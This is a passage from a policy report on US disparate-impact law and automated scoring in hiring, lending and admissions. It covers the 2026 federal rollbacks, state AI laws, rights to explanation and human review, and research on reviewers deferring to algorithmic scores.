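A low ratio also doesn't identify the cause. In the example, the software might have passed 100 of the 200 men and 50 of the 100 women, and interviewers might then have picked 60 of those men and 20 of those women. The software passed half of each group, so a claimant who blamed it would lose. *Wards Cove* requires her to isolate the practice that caused the disparity, and Congress left that part of the decision in place. The 1991 act makes an exception when the parts of a process can't be separated for analysis, allowing her to challenge the whole process as one practice. This could help someone facing a model whose inputs nobody can disentangle.

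Even a large gap with a known cause may be lawful. For example, a hospital might have a ratio of 0.67 because it requires a nursing licence, and have an excellent reason for requiring one.

### What counts as a good reason

Since 1978 employers have had official instructions for proving that reason, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted jointly. The Guidelines recognise three kinds of evidence:

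- Criterion-related validity means that scores correlate with important elements of how people behave at work.
- Content validity means that the test contains a representative sample of the job, such as a typing test for a typist.
- Construct validity means that the test measures a characteristic, such as numerical reasoning, that matters for success in the job.

The insurer would probably need the first kind, which means showing that trainees with high ranks had turned out better than trainees with low ones. But it would first have to decide what "better" means, and if it used managers' ratings, those could carry the same prejudice as the ranking. Title VII's words "job related" give a court grounds to ask whether the outcome itself matters to the job, which a correlation between rank and outcome can't show.

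Validation studies also take a lot of work. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) counts 34 "essential" items that an employer must document for criterion-related validity, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. Small employers could not do this much work, though a large vendor could.

### The Justice Department's argument

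On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. An executive order can't amend Title VII, so the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the rest of the government legal advice, had to argue that the statute is narrower than most people had thought. It did so on 9 June 2026, in an opinion for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC).

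The Office argues that the Constitution promises equal treatment by the government, not equal results. But an employer that people can sue over unequal results has a reason to adjust its decisions by race. The main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about the fire department in New Haven, Connecticut. White firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Court held that this was unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. The Office reasons that since the government may not order employers to discriminate by race, it may not pressure them to do so either.

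The Office reads the 1991 statute as a device for exposing practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination, without concluding that the statute is void, and changes each step of the analysis to fit. The claimant must prove, with more than statistics, that the specific practice caused the gap. Courts should presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks are job-related, and an employer needs only a rational business purpose. Any alternative must work just as well, including on cost, and the claimant loses if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable".

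On this reading, the insurer could defend the penalty for gaps by saying that it wants trainees who stay. The graduate would have to prove that a ranking without the penalty worked equally well, and any reasonable doubt would count against her. This is hard to prove about a model. After more than three years, Upstart and its monitor could not agree on when a fairer lending model is accurate enough.

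The opinion does not cover age claims, which come under a different statute, so it contains no argument against the age claims in the Workday case.

### How good is the argument?

On 1 July a group of former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary of the dispute, sets out their arguments. They argue that since 1964 Title VII has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which is language about effects. They say the Office relies on an opinion in *Ricci* that Justice Scalia wrote only for himself, and does not address how the majority reconciled the two kinds of claim. The Office also cites *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision that narrowed the Voting Rights Act, but they note that the case was about drawing electoral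 districts by race.

The former officials are more convincing on the wording of the statute. Congress required the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job related, and a presumption in the employer's favour nearly removes that requirement. The Office has a stronger argument about alternatives. It quotes *Wards Cove*, and the 1991 act tells courts to use the law on alternatives as it stood the day before that decision. But four justices had already used the same language in 1988.

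The constitutional worry also predates this administration. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims about housing, but the majority warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise "serious constitutional questions". The Office treats that warning as a reason to weaken the employer's burden. One could equally read it as describing the existing test, which already lets an employer win by giving a good reason.

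The former officials also complain, less persuasively, that the Office offers no evidence that the law pushes employers into race-based decisions. The law pushed New Haven into such a decision, and some of the lenders that Black and colleagues studied compare finished models by their effects on racial groups before choosing one. Defenders of disparate impact can accept this and deny that it is wrong, because a lender that picks the model with the smaller gap applies it to everyone, and no borrower gains or loses points for their race. The Office considers that irrelevant because, in its view, changing a neutral policy to alter the racial balance is intentional discrimination against whoever does worse under the new policy. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case raising this question about admissions to a selective public high school in Virginia.

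If the Office is right about that, its own version of the test is hard to obey. Suppose a vendor offers an employer a model that is as good as its current one but has a smaller racial gap. Under the third step, refusing to switch would be evidence of intentional discrimination, but on the Office's own account, switching to shrink the gap would also be intentional discrimination.

The Office raises a more practical objection, that almost every hiring criterion disadvantages some protected group and is therefore open to challenge. This has some force, because an employer with a sensible requirement may still have to pay for a validation study or a lawyer. But a law that punishes only intent has a drawback specific to software. It gives employers a reason not to measure their tools' results, since an employer that has never measured them can hardly have intended them. The former officials call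 disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check whether automated tools create unjustified barriers. The gaps at pymetrics came to light because researchers had figures for every position, and those gaps could have arisen without anyone intending them.

### How far the retreat has gone

Some of the federal changes are law and others are still plans. The position in early December 2026 is as follows.

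| Measure | Field | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14281 | All three | In force since April 2025 |
| Removal of disparate impact from the Justice Department's Title VI regulations | Universities and others with federal funding | Final since December 2025 |
| Removal of disparate impact from Regulation B | Lending | In force since 21 July 2026; two lawsuits, apparently undecided |
| Justice Department opinion on Title VII | Employment | Issued in June 2026; does not bind courts |
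| Removal of the federal housing department's disparate-impact rule | Mortgages | Proposed in January 2026 |
| Rescission of the Uniform Guidelines | Employment | Planned, to take effect in January 2027 |
| End of annual workforce reports | Employment | Proposed in July 2026 |

### Lending: the rule and the statute

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination by lenders. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the act, stated that Congress had intended the test from *Griggs* to apply to credit. A lender could therefore break the law unintentionally, unless its practice met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has now deleted this language. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the CFPB adopted the rule as proposed despite roughly 64,500 comments,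 most of them opposed.

Under the revised Regulation B, the act does not provide for an "effects test". Lenders still may not use a neutral-looking criterion as a deliberate stand-in for a protected trait, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* points out. Compliance therefore depends on the lender's purpose. A lender may mark down graduates of colleges with high default rates to avoid losses, but it breaks the new rule if it uses the same model to avoid Black borrowers.

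The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and stops for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes.

The CFPB has a stronger textual argument than the Justice Department has about Title VII, because Congress never wrote disparate impact into the credit statute. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court said that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and when that reading fits the law's purpose. The credit act bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits, and it is debatable whether those words refer to consequences. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, counters in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that a Senate report explicitly endorsed the *Griggs* approach and that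 Congress amended the act several times over 50 years without objecting to the regulation. The Supreme Court has never decided the question, and since 2024 courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. A borrower can still bring a disparate-impact claim, but she would have to persuade a judge that the CFPB is wrong.

Two lawsuits ask courts to strike the rule down. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another non-profit group and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) describes BLDS as a provider of statistical analysis to banks and others, and SolasAI as a software developer. Both companies therefore have a commercial interest in lenders continuing to test their models. According to the NCLC article, the plaintiffs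 object to the rule's substance and to the process behind it, including a comment period of only 32 days, but did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it decides. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, as Rouzer announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

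Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act, and *Inclusive Communities* still allows disparate-impact claims under it. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, has proposed to delete its regulation on how such claims work. The department does not call the claims invalid and would leave their scope to the courts (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026). A bank that uses one model for mortgages and car loans could therefore face a federal disparate-impact claim over the mortgages while the CFPB maintains that no such claim exists for the car loans.

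The change in supervision may matter more than any of this, since lenders told Black and colleagues that they searched for fairer models largely because examiners would ask about it. Cooley reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair-lending exams.

### Universities: nobody left to bring the claim

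Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly every American university. Its text refers only to discrimination, but for decades federal regulations extended it to disparate impact. In 2001 the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private individuals can't sue to enforce those regulations. A rejected applicant with a disparate-impact complaint therefore had to rely on a federal agency to pursue it.

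The Justice Department's final rule removes disparate impact liability from its Title VI regulations. National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025) reports that the rule covers schools, state agencies, non-profits and contractors, and that intentional discrimination remains unlawful. The rule did not amend the Education Department's own Title VI regulations, but the executive order told every agency to stop relying on disparate impact. The federal government has therefore almost entirely stopped using disparate impact to police race discrimination in admissions. If an essay-scoring system gave one racial group lower scores without good reason, it would be hard to challenge under federal law unless someone had intended that effect.

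The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that unequal results can still be evidence of intent to discriminate, and the Justice Department is gathering quarterly admissions data. A gap in admission rates could help the department show that a university deliberately favoured one group, even though the same gap would no longer oblige the university to justify a neutral criterion.

### Employment: losing the instructions and the figures

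The EEOC planned to publish a final rule in November 2026 rescinding the Uniform Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission sent the rescission to the White House for review, but it appears not to have published the rule yet. The federal personnel office has already dropped the Guidelines from its hiring regulations.

Employers may be worse off if the EEOC rescinds the Guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) argues that rescission would not change the claimant's case or the employer's defence, since both are in the statute, but would remove the accepted method of proving the defence. An employer with a sound validation study could no longer be sure that a court would recognise it as sound. The four-fifths ratio would also lose its official source, though judges could still use it and other agencies could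 still apply the Guidelines.

The proposal would end the workforce reports that private employers with 100 or more workers have filed every year since the 1960s. The reports give the number of employees in each kind of job by race and sex. The EEOC argues that collecting such data without a specific complaint may encourage employers to discriminate and may be unconstitutional. It also cites the burden, which it has estimated at 5.2 million hours and about $273 million a year. Because the reports count employees rather than applicants, they could never show whether a particular score was at fault, but they could show an investigator where to look. The commission could still demand records from an employer after a complaint, but an applicant who doesn't know that software scored her is unlikely to complain.

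The commission is also revising what it tells employers about particular criteria. In October 2026, it voted to withdraw its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal histories, according to Colvin (2026) in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. Its enforcement plan through 2029 prioritizes intentional discrimination (Arnall Golden Gregory, *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission*).

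Applicants can still bring the same claims in court. Title VII still contains the three steps and allows private suits, and a judge may disregard the Justice Department's opinion. But applicants lose a public agency with the power to investigate on their behalf, and few can afford the experts that the first step requires.

### State law, and the federal effort against it

States can apply their own standard. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general announced in guidance that they would keep enforcing civil-rights protections in lending, employment and education (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that disparate impact may break state law, and Maryland wrote protection against discriminatory effects into its housing law in May. Massachusetts, which forced Earnest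 to change its criteria, has its own credit-discrimination statutes, so it doesn't need Regulation B to bring another such case.

Illinois has gone further for hiring software. Since 1 January 2026, its Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in recruitment and hiring if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group, whatever the employer intended. It also bans using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups and requires employers to give notice that they use AI. In December 2025, New Jersey's civil-rights agency adopted broader rules on disparate impact, which also apply to human decisions and explain how the test works for automated hiring tools.

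The federal government has tried to stop states from setting their own AI rules. A 2025 budget bill included a moratorium on state AI laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 act on the grounds that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to produce false results. It told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when state laws requiring changes to a model's "truthful outputs" conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices.

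That last argument doesn't apply well to hiring and lending scores. A score of 61 out of 100 is true or false only as a prediction of some target. An employer that changes the target from "rated highly by past managers" to "sold the most" changes what the score predicts but doesn't make the score false. The argument is stronger against a law that required a lender to report a lower risk of default than its data supported.

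An executive order can't override a state law; only an act of Congress or a court ruling can. A task force that sues over "AI laws" would also have trouble challenging New Jersey's rules, because they apply equally to recruiters who review applications by hand. Executive Order 14281 opened another route by directing the attorney general to determine whether federal law or the Constitution overrides state disparate-impact rules in general. The Office of Legal Counsel's argument could have its largest effect here. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection binds the states too, so if the Supreme Court accepted that disparate-impact liability pressures employers into racial discrimination, the laws of Illinois and New Jersey could be challenged on the same grounds as Title VII.

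## Can a refused applicant find out why and have the decision changed?

A discrimination case can take years, and many refused applicants would settle for an explanation and a second review. An applicant would need to learn that software scored her, get the reasons, correct any wrong data and have a person reconsider the decision. American borrowers have had a right to know why they were refused since the 1970s. Job and university applicants have much weaker rights, although some states are adding to them.

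### Learning that software was involved

The graduate's refusal email didn't mention a ranking, and most American states would not have required the insurer to mention one. New rules in Colorado and California take effect on 1 January 2027, but they cover different tools.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lets an institution whose tool "materially influences" a decision give notice through a prominent link near the application form. Staney's *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026) describes, from a recruiter's point of view, the detailed rules that the attorney general adopted on 19 November. If the employer looked at a score before or during the decision, the state presumes that the score influenced it. In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples and interviews every candidate, but also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies to her, though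 she can probably rebut it with evidence of her own review. She could not rebut it if she had simply hired the top-ranked candidate.

California's rules cover fewer tools. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only to businesses that use the output without human involvement and exceed certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue. Human involvement requires a reviewer who can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The insurer's recruiter might pass this test for the 40 files she opened, but not for the other 360. The insurer might therefore owe the graduate a notice without realising it, because it would be making the mistake the ICO found among British employers.

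Colorado's law may have little effect at first. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that a federal court has barred the attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, from doing so until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block it. According to Staney, that order was still in place in early December.

### Reasons for a refused loan

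Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender must normally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse-action notice that gives the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant how to ask for them. It can't just say that her score was too low. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires it to name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors.

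The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says that lenders must explain a refusal even if their model is too complicated for their own staff to follow. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) covers the sample form, a checklist of common reasons that many lenders copy. Ticking a box on it satisfies the law only if the reason is specific and is one of the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender that refused someone because of where she shops could not tick "insufficient income" just because it was the closest option.

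The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The duty to give reasons is in the statute and the regulation, which the bureau did not withdraw. The regulation's official commentary, as quoted by CDIA, the credit bureaus' trade association, still requires the actual reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. So a lender with an opaque model is in much the same legal position as before, but has less reason to expect the bureau to check the reasons it gives. States can still check, and the Massachusetts attorney general alleged, among other things, that Earnest gave inaccurate reasons.

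No equivalent federal rule covers jobs or university places. Colorado's act comes closest. Within 30 days of a refusal, the institution must describe in plain language the decision and the part the tool played in it. The applicant can then ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of the personal data it used. But the act does not expressly require the institution to give the principal reasons for the refusal. "Our ranking software placed you below the applicants we interviewed" would describe the tool's role accurately without mentioning the gap in the graduate's CV.

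### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

European law goes further when a decision is automated in the sense of GDPR Article 22. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a case in which a mobile-phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given him the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires, and another court then had to decide what the company must hand over.

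CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking law, lists what that second court, in Vienna, wanted disclosed: the mathematical formula, the value the customer received on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. The court also wanted a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after the customer's, presumably so that he could check whether the company had applied the formula consistently.

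In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the customer is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied, clear enough for him to understand which of his data it used and how. A formula does not satisfy this, because most people could not use it to challenge a decision. The Court suggested that the company could tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result.

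Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. The Court held that a company must give the material it claims is secret to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. A country can't have a rule that trade secrets always or normally defeat the request. CDBF thinks the judgment may also help interpret the separate right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act.

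### Working out the reasons from a model

A model produces a number, so a lender that has to give reasons must derive them. Suppose it uses this formula and refuses anyone who scores below 520:

score = 500 + 10 × (years of credit history) − 2 × (percentage of card limit used) + (income in thousands of dollars)

One applicant has four years of credit history, uses 45% of her card limit and earns $50,000. Her score is 500 + 40 − 90 + 50 = 500, so the lender refuses her.

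A feature-contribution explanation shows how many points a refused applicant lost for each fact about her, compared with a reference applicant that the lender has to choose. The commentary to Regulation B allows the lender to use the average of all applicants or the average of those who scored at or just above the cut-off.

| | Refused borrower | Average of all applicants | Her points against that average | Average just above the cut-off | Her points against that average |
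|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 4 years | 12 years | −80 | 5 years | −10 |
| Card limit used | 45% | 30% | −30 | 38% | −14 |
| Income | $50,000 | $60,000 | −10 | $46,000 | +4 |
| Score | 500 | 620 | −120 | 520 | −20 |

Compared with all applicants, her main problem is a short credit history, which accounts for two thirds of the difference. Compared with people who barely passed, her main problem is her card balance, and her income counts in her favour. Two lenders with the same model and the same applicants could therefore truthfully give her different principal reasons if they compared her with different groups.

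A counterfactual explanation, which the Court of Justice suggested, gives a change that would have reversed the result. If the borrower had used 35% of her limit instead of 45%, she would have scored 520 and got the loan. On a card with a $10,000 limit, she would need to pay off $1,000. Two more years of credit history or another $20,000 of income would also have been enough. Here too, the lender chooses what to tell her, and it would help her most by mentioning the change she can make soonest. If the notice begins with her short credit history, she may think she should wait, when she might qualify next month by paying down her card.

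The two kinds of explanation can differ more when facts interact. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is a common way to calculate contributions in a complex model. The lender starts with the reference applicant's data, swaps in the borrower's facts one at a time and records how much the score changes at each step. It then averages each fact's effect over every possible order.

Suppose another lender's model gives everyone 540 points, but takes off 60 only from people who have both a short history and a heavily used card. A borrower with both scores 480. If the lender swaps in the short history first, the score doesn't change, and swapping in the card then lowers it by 60 points. In the other order, the history lowers it by 60, so the average is 30 points each. She could easily conclude that paying off her card would raise her score by 30 points to 510, still below the cut-off of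 520. It would actually raise her score by 60, because the penalty applies only to people with both, and she would get the loan.

The contributions are a correct way to divide up the shortfall, but they do not predict what will happen if she changes something. A counterfactual does, as long as the lender keeps the same model until she reapplies.

### True reasons and good reasons

An explanation can be accurate even when the criterion it describes is bad. When Earnest still penalised applicants for their college's default rate, "too many people from your college have failed to repay" would have been a specific, true and clear reason for a refusal. A borrower could object that she isn't responsible for those people, but the rules on notices would not require the lender to answer.

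The graduate would have the same problem. The insurer might tell her that she would have ranked 35th instead of 212th without the eight-month gap. This would be useless as advice, because she can't go back and fill the gap. It would be her first evidence about the criterion, but the insurer would still not have justified using the criterion.

Explanations of this kind also take the model's target as given. Upstart's model, for example, predicts early repayment as well as default. If a lender using such a model refused an applicant partly because she was likely to repay too soon, a list of the features that lowered her score might not reveal that. She would probably assume the lender thought she wouldn't repay.

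### Correcting the file

An applicant who knows the reasons may find that one is based on a mistake. Under the FCRA she can dispute information in her credit file, and the bureau must normally investigate within 30 days and correct or delete what it can't verify. Colorado's act will let people correct inaccurate personal data that a tool used, but it excludes "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The graduate could have the insurer correct a record that showed an 18-month gap instead of an eight-month one, but she could not dispute the 61 points themselves.

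Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, argue that job seekers already have the rights that borrowers have. In January 2026 they filed their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* in a California state court against Eightfold AI, a vendor whose customers include Microsoft and Chevron, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, they allege that Eightfold drew on sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub, inferred applicants' attitudes and abilities, and ranked them from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". Employers then allegedly used the rankings to filter people out before anyone read their applications. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly labelled people as "team player"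 or "introvert".

The case, now in federal court, depends on whether such a score is a "consumer report". Under the FCRA, the term covers information about someone's character or personal characteristics that an employer uses in hiring, if it comes from a consumer reporting agency. Such an agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates this kind of information for others. If Eightfold's scores qualify, an employer must get the applicant's written permission before obtaining one. Before it rejects her because of the report, it must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. She would then get notice while an error could still be fixed. She could also sue, which she can't do under Colorado's act.

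MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports Eightfold's defence that employers build its software into their own systems for their own use, and that the FCRA does not govern software that analyses what applicants supply. The second argument is weaker if Eightfold also gathers data from elsewhere, which the plaintiffs allege and a court would have to establish. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) notes that Congress passed the statute in 1970, long before algorithmic hiring, but the statute's age doesn't determine whether its broad definition covers these tools.

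A 2015 ruling favors Eightfold. A judge in California held that LinkedIn's "Reference Searches", which gave employers a list of people who had worked at the same company as an applicant, were not consumer reports (Mintz, 2015). But a list of former colleagues differs considerably from a prediction of success. The CFPB's 2024 circular on algorithmic scores for hiring supported the plaintiffs' position, but the bureau withdrew it on the same day as its circulars on credit notices.

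Even a complete victory would do little to help an applicant challenge the criterion behind her score, because disputes under the FCRA concern whether information is complete and accurate. She could show that she never worked at a company listed in her profile and have that data corrected, but it is much harder to show that 2.5 out of 5 is an inaccurate prediction of her success.

### Asking a person to look again

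Human review is the only one of these rights that could let an applicant challenge the criterion itself, because a person can decide that a gap in a CV shouldn't matter. Because a token review would be worthless, Colorado's act defines what makes a review meaningful. The reviewer must have training in how to review and authority to approve, change or override the decision. She must consider the available relevant primary evidence, such as the CV itself, and "not default to the system output". She must also have enough information to understand what the output is for, its limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it, though this need not include the source code or the model's weights.

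According to Staney, the attorney general's rules give the institution 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to finish the review, and they bar AI from assisting. But the right applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". It also suits lending better than hiring, because a bank can still make a loan it refused by mistake, while an employer may have filled the post before the 45 days are up.

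California's version has a large exception for hiring and admissions. Businesses must generally offer either a way to opt out of automated decisions or an appeal to a human who can overturn them. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they don't have to offer either for a tool that only assesses someone's ability to perform, if it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The insurer would presumably describe its ranking as such a tool. The graduate would then have to dispute whether the ranking works, which she can't do without data.

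### Do people correct a score or copy it?

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington tested how people respond to biased AI recommendations. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations. In each scenario, a participant saw five CVs. Two were from white men, two were from equally qualified men from one other group (Asian, Black or Hispanic), and one was from an unqualified candidate, included to disguise the study's purpose. Names and memberships indicated race. Some participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI, which the researchers had set to be neutral or to favour one group to different degrees.

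People who received no AI recommendations, or neutral ones, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. Those whose recommendations favoured one group favoured it too, up to 90% of the time when the bias was severe. The recommendations influenced even some people who considered them poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand raised the selection of candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes by 13%.

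Because the qualified candidates were equally good, participants had little reason to resist the AI. The experiment can't show that they would have passed over a clearly stronger candidate. But applicants near an employer's cut-off are often close to equal, so even a weak recommendation could decide which of them gets an interview.

Professional recruiters can also stop paying attention, and a better tool may make this worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess 44 CVs each, with AI advice of varying quality. Recruiters given the better AI spent less time and effort, accepted its choices more readily and were less accurate than those given the weaker one. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen found a similar problem when they asked online participants to predict whether borrowers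 would default or whether defendants would break the conditions of their release. Advice from a model improved the participants' predictions, but they could not tell when the model was likely to be wrong and did not rely on it less when it performed badly.

The best evidence on the other side comes from a field study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020). They studied staff who used a risk score to help screen calls to a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. A technical fault had caused the system to display some scores wrongly. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when overriding the tool required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, whereas a recruiter with an afternoon to review 40 files has much less information beyond the score.

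This fits the primary-evidence requirement in Colorado's definition. The requirement not to default to the output is harder to satisfy, because the people in these experiments presumably didn't think they were defaulting to anything. An employer could come closer to satisfying it by having the reviewer read the application and record a judgement before she sees the score. It could also slip in some cases with deliberately wrong scores and count how many she catches. Without a check like that, if reviewers uphold 98% of refusals, the tool could be very good or the reviewers could be copying it.

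### Ben Green's objection

Green draws a stronger conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee public bodies' algorithms and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that requiring oversight makes it easier to adopt a tool that should never have been in use, because everybody believes someone is there to catch its errors.

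Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have to be able to review and reject that case before the agency went ahead. Green was writing about government, and a private insurer has no comparable public to persuade, but the demand for evidence could easily apply to it too. An insurer that relies on its recruiter as a safeguard could test whether she ever advances a good applicant ranked 212th. In the invented case she never opened a file ranked below 40th, so she could not have done so.

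A person can accept most of Green's evidence and still support a right to review. The policies he criticises use human oversight to justify a tool in general, while an applicant who appeals adds new information about one case. The graduate can tell the reviewer that she was caring for a parent, which she had no way to say on the form. A reviewer who would have copied the ranking on a first reading may respond differently to a fact that was not in the model's data.

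### The moral crumple zone

Putting a person at the end of an automated process also changes who gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame for a failure despite having had only limited control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish argues that public accounts of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 concentrated on the operators' errors and gave too little weight to the systems that had confused them.

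The insurer's recruiter could easily become one. If a regulator asked who had decided to refuse the graduate, the insurer could name her, though she may not have known that gaps lowered a score. Rules like Colorado's could make her position worse if the insurer responds by having her sign a form for every decision without giving her more time.

They could also protect her. An employer rebuts the state's presumption partly with evidence that the decision-maker had the time reasonably necessary for an independent review, so a manager who allows 20 seconds per file creates a problem for the company as well as the recruiter. But Elish's idea shouldn't become a general excuse. A recruiter who has the authority, information and time to catch an obvious mistake, and still approves it, deserves some of the blame.

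### Cost, gaming and trade secrets

Businesses say these rights are too burdensome. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) responds for the US Chamber of Commerce to an October draft of Colorado's rules. He complains that the state never estimated the cost of compliance, that a deployer may be unable to trace every source of its vendor's data, and that the draft's presumption "conflates correlation with causation", since a trained reviewer who independently reached the tool's conclusion would still trigger it. The complaint about causation is logically fair, but the employer knows how its reviewer reached her decision and the applicant doesn't, which is a good reason to make the employer produce the evidence. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organisations asked Colorado for stronger rules instead.

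The time needed for reviews depends mainly on how many people ask for one. The insurer refused 380 of its 400 applicants. Reviewing all of them at 15 minutes each would take 95 hours for a single trainee post, which an employer could reasonably call excessive. If one in ten asked, it would take less than ten hours. But those who ask may not have the strongest cases, since confident people and people with lawyers in the family are probably more likely to appeal.

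The risk of gaming is a serious objection to only some disclosures. If a lender reveals that high card balances lower its score, applicants may pay off their cards, which leaves them with less debt and benefits the lender too. If an employer reveals that its software counts the word "bookkeeping", applicants will add the word to their résumés without learning any bookkeeping. The risk is greatest where people can change the measurement without changing what it stands for. A criterion that can be gamed this way isn't necessarily a poor one, since even a good exam becomes useless if everyone sees the questions beforehand.

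Crenshaw argues that disclosing scores would threaten trade secrets because people could use them to reconstruct a model. He is right about simple models. The first lender's formula contains a constant and three weights, so four borrowers with sufficiently different finances could work it out exactly by comparing their scores. A model with hundreds of interacting inputs would take far more scores to copy, and a single counterfactual reveals very little of it. Crenshaw would prefer that institutions disclose the categories of data behind a score instead of the score. That would protect the formula, but an applicant who learned only that the lender had used "credit history" could not tell whether it had helped or hurt her.

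In Europe an authority or a court makes this judgement, whereas in Colorado the institution makes it first and has to tell the applicant only that it has withheld something. If she suspects that the secret is just an embarrassing criterion, all she can do under the act is complain to the attorney general.

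## Do audits and impact assessments hold anyone to account?

Refused applicants see only their own results, so few of them could show that a tool treats a whole group badly. Bias audits and impact assessments make the institution, or someone it pays, check for this without anyone having to complain first. New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, and it has been in force long enough for outsiders to study the results.

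### What New York City requires

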